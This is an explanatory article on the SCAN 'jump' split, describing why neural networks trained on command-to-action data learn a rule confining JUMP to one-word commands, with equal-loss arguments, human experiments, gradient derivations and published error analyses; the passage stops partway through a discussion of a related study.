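# Why neural networks learn a wrong rule that fits their training sentences, and how such rules are detected

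## What the jump test shows a network and what it asks

Compositional generalisation is the ability to interpret a new combination of familiar parts. A person who has learned the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" shows it by carrying out "jump twice" correctly at the first attempt. Neural networks that learn from example sentences often fail at this. Since 2018 researchers have studied the failure using a small artificial language of commands, which a network learns to translate into sequences of actions. In the jump test, the training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, with the answer JUMP, among thousands of longer commands that use other verbs. The network is then tested on longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", for which the correct answer is JUMP JUMP.

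At least two rules fit those training data perfectly. Under the compositional rule, which the test's designers intended, "twice" repeats whatever comes before it, and every other word likewise does the same thing to "jump" as to "walk". The wrong rule confines the action JUMP to one-word commands. It fits because no training command of two or more words has JUMP in its answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, worded it as "any sentence with more than one word should not contain the 'jump' action". They expected a model with no special provision for composition to learn such a rule easily, since it fits the training data and may lower the training error fast. How fast it does so has to be measured by experiment. Every test command has at least two words and needs JUMP, so a network that followed the wrong rule exactly would get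 every one wrong.

### The commands and their translations

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the language as SCAN, a simplified version of the CommAI navigation tasks. They wanted a controlled way to examine a dispute that went back to the 1980s. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others had argued that neural networks only form associations, and so cannot capture how people systematically combine words. On Fodor's view, anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" must also understand "jump twice".

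SCAN has 13 input words: the verbs "walk", "run", "look" and "jump", the word "turn", the directions "left" and "right", and the function words "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". It has six output actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A primitive is a basic command for a single action, such as "jump" or "turn left". A composed command combines a primitive with other words.

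The grammar produces few enough commands to count by hand. Four of the verbs can stand alone or take a direction in one of three forms ("jump left", "jump opposite left", "jump around left", and the same with "right"), which makes seven phrases for each verb. The fifth verb, "turn", always needs a direction and so has six. Each of these 34 phrases can appear alone, with "twice" or with "thrice", which gives 102. A full command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the whole data set has 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands. The longest have nine words, such as "jump around left thrice and run around right thrice", which takes 48 actions.

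Each command has exactly one correct translation, which follows from the meanings of its words and their order.

| Command | How the words combine | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| jump twice | "twice" repeats the action | JUMP JUMP |
| look opposite left twice | "opposite left" puts two left turns before the action; "twice" repeats all three steps | LTURN LTURN LOOK LTURN LTURN LOOK |
| jump around right | "around right" alternates a right turn with the action, four times | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
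| jump opposite left after walk around left | "after" puts the second half of the command first | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

"Twice" and "thrice" take precedence over "and" and "after", so "walk and jump twice" means WALK JUMP JUMP. Some papers use longer names for the actions. For example, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) uses I_TURN_LEFT and I_LOOK where Lake and Baroni use LTURN and LOOK.

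### How a network learns to translate them

Lake and Baroni used sequence-to-sequence models, which consist of two networks trained together. The encoder reads the command one word at a time, and the decoder writes the answer one action at a time.

The model first replaces each word with its word embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts. The network receives neither the spelling of "jump" nor its English meaning, so it can learn what "jump" has in common with "walk" only from the training examples. At each word *t*, the encoder computes a new hidden state, *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ), from its previous state and the embedding *w*ₜ of the current word. The state after the last word represents the whole command.

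The decoder starts from that final state. At each step it updates its own state using the action it has just written, then assigns a probability to each of the six actions and to a marker that ends the sequence. In the plain version, the decoder gets all its information about the command through a single vector. Attention lets it use the encoder's states at all the words. At each step, it computes a weight for every word and uses the weighted sum of those states to help choose the next action.

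Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. The loss at each position in the correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct symbol, and the loss for a command is the sum over positions. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability near zero gives a large loss. After every example, the backpropagation algorithm computes how each weight in the network contributed to the loss, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

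The score on the test is exact-match accuracy, the share of commands for which the whole output sequence is correct. A network that answers "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP JUMP scores the same as one that answers WALK, and an output with one wrong action among 48 counts as wrong.

### Three ways of dividing the data

The meaning of a SCAN score depends on which commands the training set leaves out. The random split assigns 80% of the commands (16,728) to training and the other 20% (4,182) to testing. The test commands are new combinations of pieces that appear in training. Lake and Baroni give the example of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", which is absent from training, although each half occurs there 83 times in other commands.

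The jump split removes from training every command that combines "jump" with other words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) defines the split using templates, which are sentence patterns with a gap for the verb. The training set contains every template filled with "walk", "run" and "look", plus the single word "jump", and the test set contains everything else. All the function words therefore appear many times in training, and the only new thing in the test is that "jump" fills a gap.

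In the turn-left split, "turn left" likewise appears in training only as a complete command and in the test set only inside longer ones. Commands such as "turn around left", where the two words are not adjacent, stay in training. The turn-left test set has 1,208 commands, far fewer than the jump test set, because "turn left" is only one of the 34 basic phrases, while "jump" appears in seven.

Sources give different sizes for the training set in the jump split. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) gives 13,204 commands, while the data set catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 14,670. Both give 7,706 test commands. The smaller figure matches the number of distinct commands the grammar allows. Without "jump" there are 27 basic phrases, or 81 including repetitions, which make 81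 + 2 × 81 × 81 = 13,203 commands, and "jump" itself makes 13,204. The larger figure counts lines in the released file, which, as Patel and colleagues explain, repeats the pair "jump" and JUMP many times. The difference between the figures implies 1,467 copies of that pair, exactly a tenth of the file. The turn-left file is built the same way, with 21,890 lines for 19,702 distinct commands.

Lake and Baroni added the copies to make sure that the network was thoroughly familiar with the primitive, raising its share to roughly 10% of all training presentations. In a run of 100,000 presentations, "jump" therefore appears about 10,000 times, whereas sampling evenly from the distinct commands would have produced it seven or eight times. Lake and Baroni report consistently worse results without the extra copies. Patel and colleagues dropped them because they do not help generalisation significantly.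 The two statements are compatible because accuracy on this split was already so low that it could not fall much further.

### The experiment of 2018

Lake and Baroni compared 180 recurrent architectures, based on the simple recurrent network and two later designs, the LSTM and the GRU. The later designs have gates that regulate how much of the old state survives each step. Lake and Baroni built each of the three kinds with and without attention, with one or two layers, with five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and with three levels of dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. They trained every architecture five times on each split, from different random starting weights, though a few runs did not finish. Each run presented 100,000 pairs of a command and its answer, drawn with replacement from the training set.

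Each split has two accuracy figures, both averaged over five runs. One is for the architecture that did best on that split. The other is for the network that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and no attention.

| Split | Distinct training commands | Test commands | Best architecture for the split | Overall-best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
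| Turn-left | 19,702 | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Jump | 13,204 | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The overall-best network got more than 99.5% of its training commands right in each of these experiments, so it had learned the training data when it failed the jump test. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure either. When Lake and Baroni cut the random training set to 4% of all commands, a little over 800, the same network still translated about 93% of the new ones correctly. On the jump split it trained on more than fifteen times as many distinct commands but got almost none of the test commands right. A different choice of size, dropout or gating within the range tested would not have fixed this, since the best of the 180 architectures averaged only 1.2%.

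The errors could also have come from the way the decoder picks its output. It chooses the most probable action at each step, which can miss a sequence with a higher overall probability. Lake and Baroni ruled this out by comparing the probabilities and finding that the networks assigned a higher probability to their own wrong sequences than to the correct ones.

They also examined the median-scoring run of the overall-best network. It correctly translated only two composed commands with "jump": "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a bare "jump", so the correct answer starts with the one action the network had practised thousands of times and continues with familiar material. These two answers break the rule that Li and colleagues described, since they contain JUMP in response to a longer command. The rule correctly predicts failure on the other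 7,704 commands, but those failures alone do not establish that JUMP was missing from every answer.

The high score on the turn-left split also needs careful interpretation. The usual explanation is that LTURN, unlike JUMP, occurs in the answers to many longer training commands, such as "walk left". But the successful network did not apply the rules of SCAN the way a person would. In the median run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined another phrase to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". For example, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that a network can be almost perfectly accurate while working quite differently from the rules in the grammar.

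### Later results on the same split

The 2018 figures came from recurrent networks trained from scratch on data that combined only three verbs with other words, and later work has shown that the results depend heavily on those conditions. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) reached 69.2% on the jump split with a convolutional network, which processes the words in overlapping windows. Patel and colleagues brought standard models close to a perfect score by adding invented verbs to the training data, while "jump" still appeared only on its own.

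Small models still struggle with the jump split. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained very small two-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on this split alone. He varied the timing of weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, but no schedule he tried produced the compositional solution. Moisio and colleagues note that small transformers generalise poorly to new linguistic structures after training on small diagnostic data sets, while the largest language models increasingly cope with tasks and languages outside their training data. They attribute much of this gap to the diversity of the training data and not to size alone.

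## Why the training loss cannot tell the two rules apart

The training loss depends only on how a network translates the commands in the training set. In the jump split, that set contains no composed command with "jump", so the loss doesn't depend on how a network would translate one. A network that follows the compositional rule can therefore have exactly the same loss as one that follows the wrong rule.

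### The equal-loss argument

Let *D* be the training set, *x* a command in it and *y* the correct answer, with symbols *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to the end marker. Let *n*(*x*) be the number of times training presents the command. The total loss of a network with weights θ is then

*L*(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ *D* *n*(*x*) Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p*_θ is the probability that the network gives to the correct symbol at position *t*, given the command and the earlier symbols. Lake and Baroni fed the decoder its own previous output half of the time instead of the correct one. That changes what the decoder sees at each step, but the sum still runs over training commands only. The extra copies of "jump" increase *n*("jump"), which makes errors on that one command more expensive and adds no other command to the sum.

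Let *f* be the function that translates every command by the compositional rule. The wrong rule forbids JUMP in the answers to longer commands but doesn't specify what to write instead. One function that follows it, *g*, treats "jump" as "walk" in every command of two or more words and otherwise matches *f*. So *g* translates "jump" as JUMP, "jump twice" as WALK WALK, and "run and jump left" as RUN LTURN WALK. The two functions agree on all 13,204 training commands and disagree on all 7,706 test commands, because *f* writes at least one JUMP for every test command and *g* never does.

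Five training commands are enough to show the effect on the loss. Suppose network F follows *f* and network G follows *g*. At each position, each network gives a probability of 0.99 to the symbol its function outputs and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other six.

| Command | Correct answer | Loss of F | Loss of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | 0.03 | 0.03 |
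| run | RUN | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| run twice | RUN RUN | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| jump | JUMP | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Training total** | | **0.12** | **0.12** |
| jump twice (held out) | JUMP JUMP | 0.03 | 12.80 |

G's loss on "jump twice" is more than 400 times F's, but training never computes either loss because the command isn't in the training set. If the training set contained it once, the total loss would be 0.15 for F and 12.92 for G.

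Even with only two candidate answers for each of the 7,706 held-out commands, 2⁷⁷⁰⁶ different functions fit the training data, and most of them follow neither rule consistently. The median network of 2018 also followed neither consistently, since it got two composed "jump" commands right and the rest wrong.

### What the 2018 measurements add

The argument applies to functions with identical outputs on the training commands. Lake and Baroni measured the accuracy of trained networks, and their figures don't establish a perfect fit. Training accuracy was above 99.5% for the overall-best network and at least 95% for the best architecture in each experiment. An error rate of 0.5% would be 66 of the 13,204 distinct commands. Accuracy also measures only whether the output symbols were right, while the loss depends on their probabilities.

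The argument still holds when the network fits the training commands imperfectly. Whatever it outputs on those commands, right or wrong, another function could give the same outputs there and different ones on "jump twice". Both functions would have the same training loss, so the loss can't tell them apart.

Equal loss does not predict failure, however. In any experiment, a right and a wrong rule can have the same training loss if they differ only on held-out commands. This was also true of the random split, where the overall-best network got nearly all the held-out commands right. In a closer comparison, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018, *Rearranging the Familiar*) trained the same kind of network on SCAN with "jump" in many combinations, and held out only the commands containing "jump around right". A rule that excluded this phrase would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the network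 translated 98.43% of the 1,173 held-out commands correctly.

When several rules fit the training sentences equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than another. The network's bias favoured the intended answers for "jump around right" but not in the jump split.

### Whether the wrong rule is a reasonable inference

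Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, doubt that the jump test has only one defensible answer. Since "jump" never occurs with an adverb in training, they wrote, it "would not be irrational" for a network to assume that "jump twice" is not a valid sentence of the language. On their account, the test requires a model to ignore a real correlation in its data.

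In *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, Baroni (2019) made much the same concession about a test he had helped design. He wrote that a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump" has a different distribution from the other verbs and refuse to use it in new contexts. He cited work by Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus (2008) on how people learn the uses of verbs in a miniature language. Natural languages do have such restrictions. English speakers say "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book", although the verbs are close in meaning.

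The absence of composed "jump" commands from the training data is strong evidence for a restriction. These commands make up 7,706 of the 20,910 commands in SCAN, or 36.9%. If someone drew ten commands at random from the whole language, the chance of drawing no composed "jump" commands would be (13,204 / 20,910)¹⁰, or about 1%. For twenty commands, it would be about one in 10,000.

Suppose a learner is deciding whether the language contains all 20,910 commands or only the 13,204 in the training set. If every command in the language is equally likely to be drawn, each draw without a composed "jump" command multiplies the odds in favor of the smaller language by 20,910 / 13,204, or 1.58. Ten such draws multiply the odds by 99, and 31 multiply them by more than a million. Even a learner that strongly favored the full language at first would have to abandon it early in training.

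Because of the copies, about a tenth of all presentations consist of "jump" alone. "Walk", by contrast, rarely appears alone and occurs in 5,942 different longer commands. A learner that tracks how words are used could take this difference as further evidence that "jump" is a special case.

All of this assumes that the commands are a random sample, but the experimenters removed the composed "jump" commands on purpose, so their absence is not evidence about the language. But a network receives no information about how its training data was selected.

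Lake and Baroni's reply is that the training data contain enough evidence for the intended rule, because the other verbs show what the modifiers and conjunctions do. They would have a learner extract a rule such as

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

in which *x* stands for any command. Once the learner knows that "jump" means JUMP, it can put "jump" in place of *x* and has nothing further to learn. Described in these terms, the training and test commands are much alike, even though the word frequencies differ.

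This reply assumes that "jump" belongs to the same class as "walk", "run" and "look", but the evidence for that is weaker than the size of the training set suggests. The thousands of longer commands contain only three verbs that can also stand alone. All three combine freely, so the generalisation to "jump" is based on three cases. SCAN also has an exception to any simple rule about verbs, because "turn" cannot stand alone and "turn twice" is not a command. Patel and colleagues added invented verbs and found that the number of verbs matters in practice too.

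Lake and Baroni recognised that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they tested this explanation by adding some composed "jump" commands to the training set. One such command is enough to refute the rule that "jump" never combines with other words. With eight of them, the architecture that had done best on the jump split still got only 38.3% of the other composed "jump" commands right. A network that had failed only because it inferred this rule should have done much better. The wrong rule may be a reasonable inference from the original data, but this result makes it doubtful that the networks failed because they inferred it.

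Loula and colleagues designed a test without an unfamiliar word. They argued that the jump test may be more about learning a good embedding for a new word quickly than about composition in the strict sense. In their "around right" test, the network saw "around left", "opposite right" and plain "right" with all the verbs during training, but never "around right". Its accuracy on the test was 2.46%. Baroni presents this test as a control for the objection about "jump", since the training data give ample evidence that "left" and "right" work the same way in other phrases.

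The control is only partial, because a learner could infer from the gap that "around right" is not allowed. The 4,476 held-out commands were 22.7% of the commands in that experiment, so a random sample of 18 would miss them all only about 1% of the time. The test does rule out the explanation that the network failed because one word was new or had appeared only in isolation.

### What people do with a word they have seen only alone

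The claim that people pass such tests easily used to rest on thought experiments, in which knowing English helps the reader find the answer. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) therefore replaced the English words with invented ones and the actions with coloured circles. They recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

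Four of the seven invented words each stood for one colour. The other three were functions, illustrated here with one of the random assignments of words to meanings:

- "fep" repeated the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" meant RED RED RED.
- "blicket" alternated the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" meant GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" put the two phrases around it in reverse order, so "dax kiki lug" meant BLUE RED.

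One colour word, "zup", had the role of "jump". In the 14 study instructions it appeared only on its own, and it then appeared in every test instruction. Participants learned each function from two examples, and the study examples stayed on the screen during the test so that memory would not limit the results. The response panel included two colours that no word stood for, which made it harder to find the answer by elimination.

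Participants placed every circle correctly on 84.3% of the test instructions for single functions, 76.0% of those that combined functions, and 72.5% of those that needed longer answers than any in the study set. These figures exclude participants who failed attention checks, as well as test phases where the participant had not completed the study phase in time. With nobody excluded, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Lake and Baroni (2023) later reported the experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, giving a single figure of 80.7% for 25 participants and ten test instructions.

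Lake, Linzen and Baroni trained recurrent networks, including the two best designs from the SCAN experiments and smaller versions of them, on the same 14 instructions. None averaged more than 2.5% on the test. The study examples were compatible with a rule that "zup" never combines with other words, just as SCAN's examples were compatible with such a rule for "jump", but most people did not adopt the rule.

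The comparison doesn't show that the compositional rule was the only reasonable one. People studied only ten instructions longer than one word, and the absence of "zup" from ten instructions is much weaker evidence for a restriction than its absence from 13,000 would be. They could also learn from the test, because a question containing "zup fep" implies that "zup" can combine with "fep". A network whose weights no longer change cannot revise its rule in this way. The participants had also used language all their lives, while the networks started from random weights.

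Their mistakes suggested some of the assumptions they brought to the task. In 24.4% of all errors, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if none of the words were functions. In 23.3% of the errors on "kiki" instructions, they joined the two parts without reversing them. Lake and colleagues called these tendencies the one-to-one bias and iconic concatenation, a preference for keeping the output in the order of the words. They suspected a third bias, mutual exclusivity, which leads people to expect different words to have different meanings.

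Two further experiments tested the biases on questions with no single correct answer. In one example, participants learned that "dax" meant RED and then had to guess the meaning of "zup", with red and blue circles available. Of the 22 people whose data counted, 18 answered with one blue circle. This preference weakened when the examples contradicted it or when more colours were available. In three trials on word order, 93.9% of the answers followed iconic concatenation. In the last experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples, and 17 gave answers that fitted all three biases.

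These biases count against the wrong rule before a learner has seen any data. If each word has its own constant meaning, "jump" has to contribute JUMP wherever it occurs. Mutual exclusivity also counts against the function *g*, which gives "jump twice" the same translation as "walk twice". The biases can also mislead a learner, since "twice" and "kiki" do not stand for single outputs. Lake and colleagues note that standard sequence-to-sequence models lack these biases.

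### Whether a network can represent the compositional rule

The overall-best network of 2018 probably has some setting of its weights that computes the right answers, so the lack of one is unlikely to explain its failure on the jump split. When trained on the random split, the same architecture got nearly all of the training and test commands right, and those two sets together make up the whole of SCAN. Some setting of its weights therefore translates nearly all composed "jump" commands correctly. That setting would also fit nearly all the training commands of the jump split, but training on that split does not find it.

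For transformers, there is an exact solution that people can read. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) created a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. The compiler calculates these weights from the program's if-then rules, without any training on examples.

The SCAN program first works out the structure of the command and then writes the actions. For "jump twice", it moves "jump" onto a stack, a list it works on from the top, and replaces the word with a general symbol, NT. It then moves "twice" onto the stack and replaces "NT twice" with a single NT. It records the rule used for each replacement and finally follows these records to produce JUMP JUMP. The rule for "twice" refers to NT rather than to any verb, so it applies to "jump" just as it does to "walk".

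The program translates every SCAN command correctly, and Shaw and colleagues verified that the compiled transformer does too. The transformer has 13 attention heads and fewer than 2,000 hidden units in the part that applies the rules. The longest examples can need up to 512 layers, although these all share one set of weights. The construction proves that a transformer can represent the compositional rule, but it does not show whether training would find such weights.

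Shaw and colleagues also studied how much of the program a training set determines. They proved that if a program contains rules that the training examples never need, some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting any prediction on those examples. They then deleted from the SCAN program every rule that the training commands did not use, both for splits that hold out long action sequences and for the MCD splits, in which the test commands combine familiar words in ways that differ as much as possible from those in training. The reduced program still got every test command right. The training commands in those splits therefore covered every rule the test required, and a learner already restricted to rules of this kind would have had what it needed.

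Ordinary training has no such restriction, since the loss compares only the final answers. When Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on the same splits in the usual way, even models with two encoder and two decoder layers fitted the training data. None scored above 13% on the test commands, and increasing the depth to 256 layers each did not help. Shaw and colleagues suspect a bias towards procedures that need fewer layers. They did not train models this way on the jump split, where the bias could be different. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* gives a general condition that is necessary and sufficient for a network to generalise compositionally.

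## How training separates "jump" from the other verbs

Equal loss doesn't explain why a network trained on the jump split fails the test, but the individual weight updates during training partly do. Training on a longer command raises the scores of the actions in its answer and lowers the scores of all other actions, which in this split always include JUMP.

### One update to the output weights

At each position in an answer, the decoder has a state *h*, a list of numbers that reflects the command and the actions written so far. Each of the seven output symbols (six actions and the end marker) has a list of weights of the same length, *w*ₖ for symbol *k*. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives the symbol a score, *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

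*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to *z*ₖ is *p*ₖ − 1 if *k* is the correct symbol, or target, and *p*ₖ if it isn't. The gradient for the weights *w*ₖ is that number times *h*. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η, from the weights:

- for the target, *w*ₖ becomes *w*ₖ + η(1 − *p*ₖ)*h*
- for every other symbol, *w*ₖ becomes *w*ₖ − η*p*ₖ*h*

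Suppose an untrained network gives each of the seven symbols a probability of 1/7, and the training command is "walk twice", so the target at the first position is WALK. The table shows how one update changes the scores in that same state, with η times the squared length of *h* set to 1 for simplicity.

| Symbol | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 0.143 | +0.857 | 0.312 |
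| JUMP | 0.143 | −0.143 | 0.115 |
| Each of the other five | 0.143 | −0.143 | 0.115 |

The answer has two more positions, whose targets are WALK and the end marker. JUMP is not the target at any of the three positions, so each update lowers JUMP's score in that position's decoder state. The same happens with every composed command in the training set, since none has JUMP in its answer. "Walk twice" lowers the scores of LOOK and RUN just as much, but "look twice" and "run twice" raise them again. Only the command "jump" raises JUMP's score.

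The 13,203 other training commands have answers averaging 14 actions, plus the end marker. In a run of 100,000 presentations, JUMP is the target about 10,000 times, while the other commands supply about 1.35 million positions where the target is something else. The total effect is smaller than these counts suggest, because each downward step is proportional to JUMP's current probability. Once that probability has fallen from 1/7 to 0.001, a further step is only about 1/143 as large.

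This argument is derived from the loss function, not from published measurements of a trained network. Real training also changes the embeddings, the encoder and the rest of the decoder at the same time. Lake and Baroni used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step using averages of earlier gradients, so their updates were not exactly proportional to the expressions above.

The derivation also does not show that training teaches the wrong rule, because a low score for JUMP in "walk twice" is correct under the compositional rule too. The update changes JUMP's score in some other state *h*′ by −η*p*ₖ(*h* · *h*′), where *k* is JUMP, so it also lowers the score in states that resemble *h*. If a network's states for "jump twice" are much like those for "walk twice", JUMP will get a low score there. If they are much like the states for "jump", the network will write JUMP once and stop.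 To get the right answer, the network needs states that combine the effect of "jump" with the effect of "twice", and no training command requires it to build them.

The closest published measurement concerns outputs that are never the target. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) trained networks to translate each word into one symbol. Their sequence-to-sequence models learned ten words in sequences of one to five words, then received sequences in which new words replaced some of the familiar ones. The total probability of the ten symbols not yet used fell to zero within a few training iterations, with or without attention, although the networks translated the training sequences perfectly. A learner that had learned the one-to-one pattern would have linked the new words to those unused symbols.

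Gandhi and Lake found the same tendency in nearly all of more than 400 simpler networks that mapped single words to objects. Their explanation, much like the derivation, is that any probability given to an unused output is taken from the target. They add that this should affect any model trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct answers, including decision trees. JUMP is a milder case, because the network does use it for one command.

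The tendency also depends on the training objective. According to *Deep daxes* (2020), adding a constraint to the loss function can lead a network to link new words with new objects.

### Where "jump" ends up among the commands

Training also updates the word embeddings, but each command changes only the embeddings of the words it contains. The embedding of "jump" therefore receives gradients from only one command, whose answer is JUMP and the end marker. The embedding of "walk" also receives gradients from thousands of longer commands, in which the network must combine it with words like "twice", "left" and "around". "Run" and "look" occur in exactly the same patterns as "walk", so a network can use much of the same processing for all three if it represents them alike. Nothing in the training set pushes the network to represent "jump" that way.

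Lake and Baroni looked for this difference in the median-scoring run of the network that did best overall. They took the encoder's final state for a command, which is a list of numbers, and searched the training set for the commands with the most similar states. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

| Command | Nearest training commands | Cosine |
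|---|---|---|
| run | look | 0.73 |
| | walk | 0.65 |
| | walk after run | 0.55 |
| jump | run | 0.15 |
| | walk | 0.13 |
| | turn right | 0.12 |
| run twice | look twice | 0.72 |
| | run twice and look opposite right thrice | 0.65 |
| | run twice and run right twice | 0.64 |
| jump twice | walk and walk | 0.19 |
| | run and walk | 0.16 |
| | walk opposite right and walk | 0.12 |

Two random lists of 200 numbers usually have a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14, so "jump" is barely closer to "run" than a random list would be, while "run" and "look" are near neighbours. When Lake and Baroni trained on the random split, where "jump" appears in many longer commands, its neighbours followed the same pattern as those of "run", so the word itself isn't the cause.

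The isolation of "jump twice" is more informative, because "twice" is familiar to the network. "Run twice" lies close to "look twice", so the network has some common way of representing repetition. But the commands nearest to "jump twice" don't contain "twice".

The output updates suggest another reason for the distance. If the state for "jump" resembled the states for longer commands, every update that lowered JUMP for those commands would also lower it for "jump", and training would have to keep raising it again. Moving the state for "jump" away from the others avoids this conflict. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the cosines are consistent with it but don't prove it. They also don't show whether the distance causes the errors, which would require causal tests inside the network. Patel and colleagues later measured how such distances change as training includes more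 verbs.

### "Turn left" as a comparison

The turn-left split offers a natural control, since "turn left" also appears in training only as a complete command. But its action, LTURN, appears in the answers to 13,146 of the 19,701 other training commands and makes up 28% of all the actions in those answers. In the jump split, JUMP appears in none of the answers to the 13,203 other training commands. In terms of the derivation, training repeatedly raises LTURN in the decoder states of longer commands but only lowers JUMP there.

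Lake and Baroni suggest that this is probably why their overall-best network reached 90.0% on turn-left and 0.08% on jump. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, give the same explanation. They trained nine kinds of recurrent network, and all did better on turn-left than on jump. Dessì and Baroni found the same with convolutional networks, which generalised almost perfectly on turn-left.

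The turn-left test is also easier because some of its answers appear in training. "Turn left twice" has the same answer, LTURN LTURN, as the training command "turn opposite left". At least 399 of the 1,208 test commands therefore have an answer that the network has already produced in full for another command. The jump split has no such overlap, because every test answer contains JUMP in a longer sequence. The overlap may explain why none of the median run's 45 errors came from "turn left twice" alone.

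The control differs from the "jump" split in its input words as well as its output actions. Li and colleagues point out that "turn" and "left" each appear with other words during training, whereas "jump" does not. "Turn around left" and "walk left" train the embeddings of both words in longer commands. Comparing the two splits therefore can't determine how much of the gap between them is due to the familiar action and how much to the familiar words.

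A network can fail even when the action it must produce is common in training. In the "around right" test of Loula and colleagues, RTURN was common in the training answers, yet the network nearly always failed. Results on turn-left also vary widely between networks trained on the same data. Eight of the nine designs that Bastings and colleagues tried scored at least 99.8% on the random split, but those eight ranged from 53.4% to 92.0% on turn-left. Their LSTM without attention got 56.5%, while Lake and Baroni's larger one got 90.0%.

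A small translation experiment suggests that a network doesn't always need to have seen the output in other contexts either. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", but all eight equivalent sentences with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions. With 100 copies of the "daxy" sentence the result was the same, and with ten or one the network got none right.

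Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with attention, with updates based on several examples at a time, and with training stopped at the best score on held-out data. Their GRU translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly, though this percentage is rough because it comes from only eight test sentences and three runs. Every training sentence other than the added one lowers the score of "daxiste", just as the composed commands lower JUMP. But 70.8% is far too high for these downward updates alone to determine whether the network can use the word in new sentences.

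### What networks write instead of JUMP

Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, examined networks' answers to see how the networks fail. Their standard transformer got an average of 3.5% of the composed "jump" commands right. From each run, they kept the stage of training with the highest accuracy on a tenth of the original test set, so a poor choice of stage doesn't explain the low score.

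In 79.8% of test cases, the transformer left out JUMP and repeated an answer from the training set, as the wrong rule predicts. For example, it sometimes answered "jump left twice" with LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. That answer also matches the function *g*, which treats "jump" as "walk" in longer commands.

But *g* keeps the structure of every command intact, whereas the transformer got the structure wrong in more than 63% of test cases. For instance, it answered "jump around left and run thrice" as though "thrice" were missing. The two percentages add up to more than 142, so at least 42% of the answers must have had both faults. A network that had learned SCAN correctly, apart from a false rule that "jump" cannot combine with other words, should still handle "thrice" in this command. These errors fit better with the isolated state that Lake and Baroni found for "jump twice" in their LSTM, although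 that was a different kind of network.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the errors of several trained models into two groups. On average, 73.8% of the errors had the wrong structure, and 23.0% had the right structure but the wrong verb. The standard deviations were 21 and 20 percentage points, so the proportions varied greatly between runs.

Under the literal wrong rule, JUMP also never appears in a longer answer. Lake and Baroni's median network broke this rule in its two correct answers, both to commands that begin with "jump and". The test set contains 81 commands that consist of "jump and" followed by a phrase without "jump", and the network answered only these two correctly.

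A simpler task gives stronger evidence that networks can fail without following the literal rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used 40 input words, each with its own output symbol, and the modifier "thrice", which repeats the symbol three times. Training included all 40 words alone and some of them with "thrice". The test combined "thrice" with the remaining words, which, like "jump", had appeared only alone in training.

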